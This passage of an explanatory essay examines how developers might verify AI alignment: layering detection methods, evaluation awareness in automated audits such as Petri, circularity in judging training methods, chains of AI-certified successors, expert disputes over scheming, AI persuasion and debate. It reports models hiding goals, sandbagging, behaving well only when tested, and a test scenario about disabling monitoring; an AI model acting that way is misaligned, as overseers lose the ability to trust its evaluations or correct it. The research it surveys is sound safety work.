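Neel Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that people should stop expecting any one method to settle the question. He doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system, whether researchers look inside the system or only at its behaviour. He recommends combining several defences, including tests of internal mechanisms, so that one may catch what another misses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes himself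 as a convert to probes, which he calls simple and boring but effective.

The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they miss the same hidden goals. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that each of three methods catches half of them without false alarms. If the methods fail independently, only about 6 of the 50 models pass all three, and a model that passes has about a 0.7% chance of having a hidden goal. If all three methods miss the same 25 models, the chance is 2.6%, the same as with one method.

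Behavioural tests and monitoring of written reasoning could easily fail together, because a model that detects a test might change both its actions and what it writes. Searching the training data doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but if a goal arises naturally, there may be no suspicious documents to find. Probes don't rely on what the model writes, and one correctly flagged a sandbagger in Taylor and colleagues' game, but the innocent models' odd habits also triggered probes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly concludes from Astra that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

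A commenter on Nanda's post points out that developers may also need to convince others that they have found a deceptive AI, and doubts that evidence from inside the network would be enough. If the commenter is right, developers would also have to produce behaviour that outsiders can confirm. When several methods find nothing, developers can test the methods on planted goals and calculate how often they miss the same ones. To apply that figure to a new model, they have to assume that the methods would be no more likely to miss the same goals when those goals arise naturally in training.

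## Can a training method be verified by evaluating the models it produces?

An audit that catches most hidden goals in models trained one way might catch very few in models trained another way. This is a problem for developers who use an audit to judge a new training method, because the method may change how well the audit works.

Suppose an AI proposes a training method, M, and claims that it stops models from developing hidden goals. The obvious check is to train some models with M and evaluate them, but the case for trusting the result is circular:

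1. Developers judge M by how its models behave in an evaluation.
2. The result is informative only if those models don't behave well merely because someone is testing them.
3. Behaving well only in tests is one of the things that developers want M to prevent.
4. To trust the evaluation, developers therefore need a reason to believe that M worked, which is what they hoped to learn from the evaluation.

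### Removing a goal or hiding it

In the earlier example, an audit catches 40 of the 50 hidden goals in 1,000 models. Suppose developers trained those models with an older method, and when they switch to M, the audit flags only 8. The drop has at least two possible explanations.

| | Models with a hidden goal | Share the audit catches | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
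| M removes the goal from most models | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| M teaches models to pass the audit | 50 | 16% | 8 | 42 |

We can compare the two explanations with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the result is under one divided by how probable it is under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(result, if M removes the goal) / P(result, if M teaches models to pass)

Both explanations predict 8 flagged models, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. M had some effect, since otherwise the audit would have flagged about 40 models. To find out which effect, the developers need a test for which the two explanations predict different results. If the test's result were five times as likely under the explanation that M removes the goal as under the other, even odds would become five to one in favor of removal, a probability of about 83%.

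Something like this can happen without any model trying to deceive anyone. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose training on insecure code had made them misbehave in unrelated conversations. One proposed fix is to mix the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard test questions, this seemed to work. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

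The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure training examples. With only 20% insecure code in the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. The researchers also tried another fix, training models further on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. These models also behaved well on the standard questions but badly when the prompt resembled code.

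On the standard questions, these models looked much like models without the problem, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The Python prompt was far more informative, but the researchers knew to try it because they had chosen the bad training data. Developers evaluating an AI's proposal may not know which prompts would bring the bad behaviour back.

### How an automated audit works

Much of the evidence that training methods are improving comes from audits that AI systems run. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for such audits. A human writes a short description of a scenario, and an *auditor* model acts it out with the *target*, the model under test. The auditor writes the user's messages, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A *judge* model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception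 and self-preservation.

In one of the original scenarios, the target is a hospital's AI assistant. It finds a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and it has a chance to disable the monitoring. The auditor checks whether the assistant disables it before recommending an expensive but effective treatment.

Anthropic warns that the average score is mainly useful for comparing models, because it depends heavily on which scenarios people choose. The improvement Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 comes from such comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Leike calls automated auditing the best measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one, and says its results match other tests and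 users' impressions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that, in about 1,800 investigations of each model, Opus 4.5 scored more than 60% lower for misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.1. This is strong evidence that Opus 4.5 behaves better in audits. To conclude that the training made it better in general, we need some reason to think that it didn't just get better at recognising audits.

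The target model had plenty of clues that it was being tested. Anthropic found that Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human users did, and that some of its messages carried dates from before the target's training had ended. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the scenarios and added a filter for unrealistic messages. Claude models' written signs of evaluation awareness typically fell by about 47%, while most of the tested models misbehaved about as often as before. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Their measure of transcript realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, without a significant change in how often the models cheated on coding tasks.

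Most of these models didn't behave worse when the tests became harder to recognise, which is moderately good evidence that they aren't just passing tests. But Anthropic doesn't know how much the changes reduced awareness of being tested that the models didn't write down. Some models also seemed to miss opportunities to misbehave once these were less obvious, which could have offset an increase in bad behaviour.

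### The data removed from Claude Opus 4.5

Leike also says in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic found and removed a training dataset that caused a lot of evaluation awareness, and that Opus 4.5 ended up both much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised tests, making it less aware of them should have made its alignment scores worse.

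The system card makes the first half of this less clear. Anthropic removed several categories of training data and environments, and judged this "partially, though not entirely, effective" at reducing the influence of evaluation awareness on behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, with rates of 17.1% and 36.3% respectively when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the models and gave them room to reason. But the rate rose later in training, and the final model mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 and more often than Opus 4.1. Leike may have been comparing the final model with an earlier version, or referring to how much the awareness affected its behaviour.

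Anthropic tested that effect more directly by suppressing patterns in the network that represent being in a test. In the automated audits, the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved modestly more, in the same mild ways as before. Suppressing random patterns had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the increase probably came from disturbing the network in any way. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 would still be substantially better than Opus 4.1 even if it were dramatically less aware of being tested.

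Anthropic only removed data, which helps because penalising the model for mentioning tests could have taught it to keep quiet about them. Anthropic also stopped training on scenarios like those in its blackmail and sabotage tests, so Opus 4.5's good results on those tests are less likely to come from practice on similar cases.

These findings count against the idea that Opus 4.5 had learned only to pass audits. They don't show how much of the improvement came from removing the data, because Opus 4.5 differed from earlier models in many other ways. To find out, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without. The early version was 2–3% more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use when asked, so a model can mention tests less often without getting worse at recognising them.

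The same kind of experiment was harder to interpret on the next model, Opus 4.6. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from the system card reporting that suppressing evaluation awareness made the model modestly more willing to help with harmful requests. The model might therefore be more willing to help with such requests in real use than in tests. Alternatively, it may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would wonder about this in real use too. Both explanations predict the result, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

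### Ways out of the circle

Developers can avoid this circularity by using evidence that doesn't depend on M having worked, but each kind of evidence requires its own assumption.

Researchers can test a training method on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given known flaws. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests seven versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related inputs. Across 108 model organisms, the training generally reduced reward hacking but made sycophancy worse. Researchers who had tested it only on reward hackers might have recommended it for sycophancy too. Testing on model organisms also assumes that a method affects natural flaws in the same way as planted ones, and this study shows that its effect can differ even between two planted flaws.

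Developers can also keep some evaluations out of the process of choosing and improving M, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a misaligned model recovered on the main measure after 35 steps of training on secure code, but took much longer to recover on some other measures. A team that watched only the main measure would have stopped too early. Held-out evaluations protect against methods that fit particular tests, provided the models haven't learned to recognise tests in general. They also stop being held out once developers reject a model for failing them and try again.

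Measurements inside the network may reveal something that behaviour doesn't. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also describes a pattern of activity, the "toxic persona", that helps cause the misbehaviour. When the researchers took a model trained on insecure code and retrained it on correct health information, this pattern weakened but didn't return to its original level. The remaining activity could make the misbehaviour reappear under other conditions, or it could be harmless. To rely on such a measurement, developers have to assume that the pattern still means the same thing after M has changed the network.

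Evaluators can also write down predictions before training. If M removes a disposition, its models should behave well even on prompts that resemble the bad training data, whereas if M only hides it, they should behave worse on those prompts. Committing to predictions in advance prevents M's supporters from explaining away whichever result they get. But predictions can distinguish only between explanations that someone has thought of, and even a reasonable prediction may be too simple. Dubiński and colleagues found that more insecure code in the mix led to more misalignment under the Python prompt on average, yet on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate amount.

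A causal account of why a training method works would help with untested cases. In *inoculation prompting*, for example, developers tell the model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable in that context, so that it won't spread to other contexts. If this works because the model understands the permission, only a prompt that gives permission should bring the behaviour back. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts with a similar form could bring it back even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train their products. The explanation was therefore at best incomplete. Anyone who relies on a causal account has to assume that no other mechanism matters, which is hard to establish for a large network.

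Finally, developers can use evaluators from a different lineage, such as another company's models. Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and judge in Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.5, so it might have overlooked faults that the two models shared. When Anthropic had earlier compared judges from three companies, it found some evidence of favouritism, as GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. In a smaller audit of a nearly final Opus 4.5, with judges from all three companies, Anthropic found that its own models still had the best safety scores. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

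This assumes that models from different companies make different enough mistakes, although they learn from much of the same text. It also doesn't help with evaluation awareness, because a target model that recognises tests can behave well whichever model is the judge.

Developers sometimes also rely on the assumption that the model isn't capable enough to fool them. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues for this separately from the audit results, partly on the grounds that the model is unreliable on complex tasks. In an artificial test, Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to take an action in real use but not during testing. The model couldn't tell the two apart and had to act at just the right rate. It failed unless it had very few chances to act. When it could reason at length without monitoring, it succeeded 63.3% of the time with 1,000 uses. The argument from incapacity is reasonable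 for current models, but it gets weaker as models improve.

### When each generation certifies the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which this question matters a great deal. People first confirm that an initial AI, Agent 0, isn't scheming. Agent 0 then helps them align Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, Agent 1 helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. Developers already do a small part of this. Sonnet 4.5 audited Opus 4.5, which then served as one of the judges for Petri 2.0, though people still wrote the scenarios and interpreted the results.

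Let q be the probability that the current agent isn't scheming. Let a be the chance that its successor isn't scheming if the current agent isn't, and b the same chance if the current agent is. Then:

q for the next agent = a × q + b × (1 − q)

Suppose q starts at 95% and a is 99%. If a scheming agent always passes on its scheming, b is 0 and q falls to about 86% after ten generations. If people still get a non-scheming successor half the time, b is 50% and q rises to about 98%. The chain's safety therefore depends heavily on b, which is how well the process works when the agent helping with it can't be trusted. The calculation keeps a and b fixed, although both may fall as the agents become harder for people to understand.

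Even agents that aren't scheming can make the chain fail. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if Agent N+1 isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, they reduce the chance to about one in 4,000. But if a 10% chance remains that all ten rest on a wrong assumption that makes them worthless, the chance of scheming is still about 2%.

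A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argues that human science corrects its mistakes because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model or a few related models would lack this protection. Leike says that once people can no longer understand what the models do, improving alignment would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

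To keep b high, developers need checks at each step that would still work if the previous agent were scheming. They could have people repeat the most important experiments, or use an older AI that they have separate reasons to trust. But an older AI may be less able to follow what the newest one is doing, so these checks will probably weaken with each generation unless developers find ways to strengthen them.

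## What do long-running disputes show about judging AI-written arguments?

When developers have no check that would work against a scheming AI, they have to judge its arguments on their merits. For example, an AI might argue that a certain kind of training cannot produce scheming. Human experts have debated such questions for years without settling them, so they may be unable to tell whether an AI-written argument is right.

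Long-running disputes among experts give some reason to worry that people can't reliably judge AI-written arguments. If 60% of experts answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, at least 40% of them are wrong. Experts who judge an AI's argument by whether they already accept its conclusion will be wrong at least as often. But people can also find a false step in an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true, so how strongly a dispute supports the worry depends on why the experts disagree.

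### Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

In autumn 2021, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a series of long online conversations with more optimistic researchers. MIRI published the logs almost unedited.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more optimistic, partly because he expected AIs to do most of the alignment work eventually. In the first log, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether that would be safe. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than having it design nanotechnology. Ngo agreed that his view depended on this point.

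Ngo thought an AI could become brilliant at a subject such as mathematics without acquiring goals in the wider world. Yudkowsky replied that the skills have too much in common, just as an AI that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. When Ngo suggested looking at what doing science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky said he hadn't "had much luck with trying to explain that" to anyone. He argued instead that people who don't know what the skills share will predictably overestimate how easily an AI could learn some of them without the others.

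That may be true, but a listener who lacks the underlying understanding cannot check it. If an AI said the same thing about its own argument, its human judges would be in Ngo's position.

Later events haven't settled the question. AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, which fits what Ngo expected. But Yudkowsky had already said that a "shallow mind" might prove a famous conjecture through memorised patterns and a huge search, and that this would have little in common with solving alignment.

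Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mainly about the speed of AI takeoff. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expected that once someone worked out how to build AI, it would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. They also disagreed about how to describe their disagreement. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more, and sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021.

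Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they differed. The only one they found that events would soon settle was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts his probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

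Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had found the two men equally credible could now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a sudden, or "hard", takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't expect it to reveal much about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas of research, because investment in theorem proving had been low. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little even about AI's mathematical ability, because the five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

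Other evidence was harder to score. In their last log, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from very little experience. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. Two weeks earlier, he had called a different result "an iota of evidence" in Christiano's favour.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post by someone who isn't an alignment researcher, concludes that four years of progress have supported Christiano's views more than Yudkowsky's. It credits Christiano with foreseeing that developers would train models on many short tasks, and that the first large gains in science would come from people working closely with AI tools. It complains that Yudkowsky's arguments rely on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about his later book with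 Nate Soares. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that his argument is about much more capable systems, so the behaviour of today's models can't refute it.

One commenter on the 2026 post reports that Christiano now gives a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. If this second-hand report is accurate, Christiano has come to doubt his own position on the main question while readers praise his record on the smaller ones.

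Some of the disagreement may have come from how the two sides communicated. In the open discussion of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a participant who seems to be Christiano attributes the disagreement to moderate differences in thinking and large differences in communication style. An AI that could restate each side's argument in the other's terms might therefore have helped, though it could not have supplied the missing observations of highly capable AI.

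### Counting the ways to scheme

The second dispute is about a single argument, which people can write down in a few lines. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks how likely ordinary training is to produce a model that behaves well in order to gain power later. He put the chance at about 25% for a model somewhat more capable than humans that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has trained on long real-world tasks. Carlsmith thinks a fairly large part of the case for expecting scheming comes down to some version of the *counting argument*:

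1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, doing well in training helps it survive and pursue that goal later.
3. Many more scheming goals than non-scheming ones are therefore compatible with good performance.
4. Unless training favours the non-scheming goals, it will probably produce a schemer.

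Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning also leads to a false conclusion. Far more functions fit a network's training data but fail on new data than fit both. If we could predict the result of training by counting these functions, we should expect neural networks to be useless outside their training data, and they aren't. Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely unless we know otherwise.

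Carlsmith did not rely on that assumption. He had more sympathy for a looser version of the argument, in which the many ways to be a schemer are a reason for concern until someone explains why training would avoid them. Evan Hubinger objected that in his own argument he counts the parameter settings that produce a behaviour, not the behaviours.

A toy model shows why it matters what we count. Suppose training picks a random string of 20 bits, and a rule that takes 10 bits to write down ignores the other 10. Then 2^10, or 1,024, strings produce that rule, but only one string produces a rule that needs all 20 bits. Simple rules therefore win often even if complicated ones are far more numerous, which is one explanation of why networks work on new data. Now suppose there is one non-scheming rule and N scheming rules, each of which takes k more bits to write down:

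odds of a schemer = N / 2^k

With 100 scheming rules and 3 extra bits each, the odds of a schemer are 12.5 to 1, or about a 93% chance. With 10 extra bits each, the chance falls to about 9%, although the simple count is 100 to 1 in both cases. We can't use the toy model to estimate how likely scheming is, because nobody knows the number of rules or extra bits for a real network, and real training doesn't pick parameters at random. The model does show that the likelihood of scheming depends on what training favours.

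The two sides are closer than the title of Belrose and Pope's post suggests. Few people now defend the strict version of the argument. Belrose says that "no evidence" can mean a negligible amount, while some critics of the post agree that the looser argument is weak but would still give it some weight. Carlsmith replied that if Belrose and Pope have direct evidence that training disfavours schemers, they should argue for that separately, because it could outweigh worries based on ignorance. A later post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, includes a similar condition in its general form of such arguments, that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

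Experiments can help with the remaining question. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels largely corrected this. The agent wasn't scheming, but researchers can use similar experiments to measure which goals training favours. The dispute reached this stage within a few months of becoming public, so it is poor evidence that experts can't make progress on conceptual arguments.

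### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about it even though they have all the relevant facts. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box. It has also put $1 million in an opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. You can now take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

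Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whatever people choose. On average, people who choose each option receive:

one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box gives more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy, p, is above 50.05%. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so whatever is in the opaque one, taking both gives you $1,000 more. Both sides accept all of this. *Evidential* decision theory recommends taking one box because that choice would be the best news about what you will receive, while *causal* decision theory recommends taking both because that choice has the best effects.

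In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21% favoured taking one. In 2020, 39% favoured both and 31% favoured one. The rest were mostly undecided or gave other answers. The change is hard to interpret because the two surveys covered somewhat different groups, but fifty years of argument had not produced agreement. If the question has a right answer, a randomly chosen philosopher who picked a side in 2020 had at most a 56% chance of giving it.

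In 2009, about 61% of decision theory specialists would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 26% would take only one, a stronger preference for two boxes than among other philosophers. The specialists may have learned something that other philosophers missed, or people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to enter the field. Anyone using the specialists' majority view to grade an AI's argument would first have to decide which explanation is right.

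This dispute best supports the worry about AI-written arguments. An AI could write an excellent paper for either answer, and philosophers could confirm that it contains no mistakes in arithmetic or logic. Many would still reject its conclusion because they disagree about what "rational" should require, and more data would not settle that.

### Paying experts to persuade each other

In all three disputes, the participants chose how to argue and when to stop. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried more structured methods. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and 80 were experts, mostly in particular risks such as AI or nuclear war. They first made forecasts alone, then worked with people from their own group, and then joined mixed teams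 in which each group could try to persuade the other. The institute offered rewards for good forecasts and good arguments.

After months of discussion, superforecasters and AI experts had not changed each other's minds much. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Participants complained about each other's arguments, but the tournament covered many subjects, so they may not have spent long enough on AI to find the source of the disagreement.

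The institute therefore ran a smaller *adversarial collaboration* in 2023, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

| Forecast | Less worried group | More worried group |
|---|---|---|
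| Tournament: AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Tournament: AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Collaboration, at the start: existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.10% | 25% |
| Collaboration, at the end: the same question | 0.12% | 20% |
| Collaboration: a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, and the sceptics hardly changed theirs. But the two groups agreed far more about the distant future than about this century (last row). The sceptics mostly expected the danger to come much later, which is easy to miss in an argument about whether AI is dangerous.

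The best short-term crux was whether an independent evaluator would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average. The groups understood each other's arguments reasonably well and made fairly similar predictions for the next few years. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how much evidence an unusual claim needs.

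By 2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%, which was close to Christiano's figure. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions did not predict how worried they were about extinction, so we can't settle the long-term question by trusting whoever has the better record so far.

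### Other reasons for disagreement

People can disagree for years and still be good judges of a new argument, because they may have started from different priors. In the collaboration, the concerned side initially put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. If an AI produced evidence that everyone agreed was ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, a concerned person should move to about 77% and a sceptic to about 1%. The gap between them would grow from 25 percentage points to 76, even though they had judged the evidence identically.

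An AI could still help here, because both people can check the factor of ten. But a government deciding whether to allow a new system needs a probability, so it would still have to choose a prior.

Some people disagree because they want different things. Two officials may agree that the risk of disaster is 1% but disagree about whether cheaper medicine is worth that risk. They could be equally good at assessing an AI's argument about the size of the risk, so their disagreement about the policy is weak evidence of how well they judge the facts.

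Missing data can keep a dispute open too. Geologists argued about continental drift for half a century, until measurements of the ocean floor in the 1960s persuaded most of them. An AI that proposed the right measurement could have shortened that argument. But disputes about very capable AI may stay open until a disaster provides the missing data.

Sometimes a new argument is enough to change most experts' minds. For a long time, many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples that persuaded most of them otherwise. In a similar example, a person checks the time on a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Their belief is true and they have good reason for it, but it seems wrong to say that they know the time. Philosophers still disagree about what knowledge is, but most quickly recognised that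 Gettier's argument was good.

Gettier's argument was easy to judge because a single counterexample refutes a claim about all cases. An AI might find similar counterexamples to arguments about alignment, and people could recognise them even on questions that have divided experts for years.

The inference from disagreement therefore does not hold in general. It is most convincing when experts have the same information, understand each other, and still disagree about which considerations should count.

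### When persuasion isn't evidence

If an AI wrote an argument that finally got the experts to agree, we would want to know whether the argument was correct or just unusually persuasive.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Whether to donate has no right answer, so the donation result measures influence, not whether AI makes people believe false things. It also doesn't measure how specialists would respond to a technical argument they could study for months.

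An earlier experiment, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), did look at accuracy. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. Extra training and instructions, such as telling the models to present a lot of information, could make them considerably more persuasive. These changes also tended to make their claims less accurate. People may have treated the number of facts as a sign of quality without checking whether the facts were true.

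The more often an AI could persuade people of a false conclusion, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that its conclusion is true. Suppose we think the conclusion is as likely to be true as false before we hear the argument.

| Author of the argument | Persuades experts if the conclusion is true | Persuades experts if it is false | Chance that it is true, if the experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
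| Ordinary human advocate | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Very persuasive AI | 95% | 85% | 53% |

The AI wins more often in both cases, but its success is much weaker evidence. Developers could estimate these rates by randomly assigning an AI to argue for true or false conclusions, on questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't. Nobody knows the answers for Newcomb's problem or for scheming in future systems, so developers would have to assume that experts are as hard to fool on those questions as on the ones in the test. Having a second AI argue the other side might also help, if it is as good at exposing mistakes as the first is at hiding them.

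### Can an AI learn to do philosophy well?

Developers would worry less about persuasion if they could train an AI to reason well about conceptual questions and report its conclusions honestly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, doubts they will manage this in time. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed him about whether AI's philosophical and strategic judgement will inevitably lag behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

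Part of Dai's worry is that making an AI look better at philosophy may be much easier than making it better, which would give people false confidence. He has also long tried to draw attention to problems he calls "illegible", meaning that decision-makers don't understand them or see why they matter. He would rather pause AI development until people understand more about what makes philosophical reasoning good, and he treats work on AI's philosophical ability as part of a backup plan.

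Dai also has a low opinion of human judgement in this area. In a comment on *What just happened*, Ngo's retrospective on the alignment field, he says that humans are "really bad at strategy and philosophy". His example is MIRI's former plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Ngo replied that the plan at least did little harm when it failed, because its first step was theoretical research. Even with hindsight, they disagree about how bad the plan was.

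In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith takes the problem seriously but thinks some people exaggerate it. He separates an AI's *capability* to do philosophy as humans would from its *disposition* to do so. He expects the capability to arrive eventually, though perhaps later than developers need it, because a superintelligence would almost certainly understand how people extend ideas such as honesty to unfamiliar cases. The harder problem is getting the AI to reason that way when it could reason differently.

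He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions may have no answer that every rational being would accept. His example is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People may extend their moral ideas to this case differently, and we may still want an AI to extend them in our way. But then we have no independent standard for grading its answer, and people don't all agree about what "our way" is.

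Carlsmith also considers philosophy harder to evaluate than the other conceptual research an AI might do. Researchers can't yet test a forecast about 2035, but they can grade the same forecaster's predictions for next month. They can check an argument that a low-stakes system is safe against what the system later does. In ethics, philosophers can find out whether people come to agree, but not whether the agreed view is right. Training an AI on that agreement would therefore, like other training for approval, reward views that people accept even if they are wrong.

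Even so, he doesn't think people must solve philosophy before building safe AI. They don't need a theory of ethics to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself out of its developers' control. An AI that is unsure about a subtle case can often ask, and people survive many philosophical mistakes. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and avoid obviously bad behaviour, then use them to help with the subtler questions. He says these first AIs could also work on safety cases, because he thinks such arguments depend less on specifically human ways of thinking, though he expects others to disagree.

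Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. The line between helpful persuasion and manipulation is often unclear, and a very capable AI could influence people in ways that existing ideas about manipulation don't cover. Before people could rely on the AI's help with other philosophical questions, they would need it to draw that line as they would want, and they might not be able to tell from its arguments whether it had.

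## Can AI assistance make hard questions checkable?

People who can't judge an AI's whole argument may still be able to judge a small part of it. In *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers and try to narrow their disagreement to a point simple enough for a human to settle. Developers can also train an AI on questions whose answers people can check, and rely on it to do equally well on questions whose answers they can't.

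### How a debate narrows a question

Suppose AI A claims that an experiment shows a new training method makes models less deceptive. AI B earns a reward if it convinces a human judge that A is wrong, and A earns one if B fails. The debate might go like this:

1. A splits its claim into three parts: the test measures deception, the code did what the report describes, and the two groups of models differed only in the training method.
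2. B attacks the third part, which it thinks is the weakest.
3. A splits that part into smaller claims, one of which is that both groups trained on the same conversations.
4. B points to a conversation that is in only one group's data.
5. The judge opens the two files and looks for that conversation.

The judge doesn't have to check the other claims, because B would have attacked one of them if it had been weaker. This saves a lot of work, but only if B can find the flaw and the judge gets the last question right.

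Even if the judge finds the extra conversation, deciding whether it could have changed the result may be hard. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting a question is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research. They also think existing methods can't properly recombine parts that are uncertain and share assumptions.

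In theory, debate can greatly extend what a judge can decide. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the standard result that a judge with only polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited ability. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder problems too.

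For example, suppose A claims that a program answers "yes" after about a million steps (2^20), and the judge has time to check only one step. A states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and B chooses that half. A then states the memory's contents in the middle of that half, and B chooses again. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If A was telling the truth, every step is right and B loses. A program that takes twice as many steps needs only one more round.

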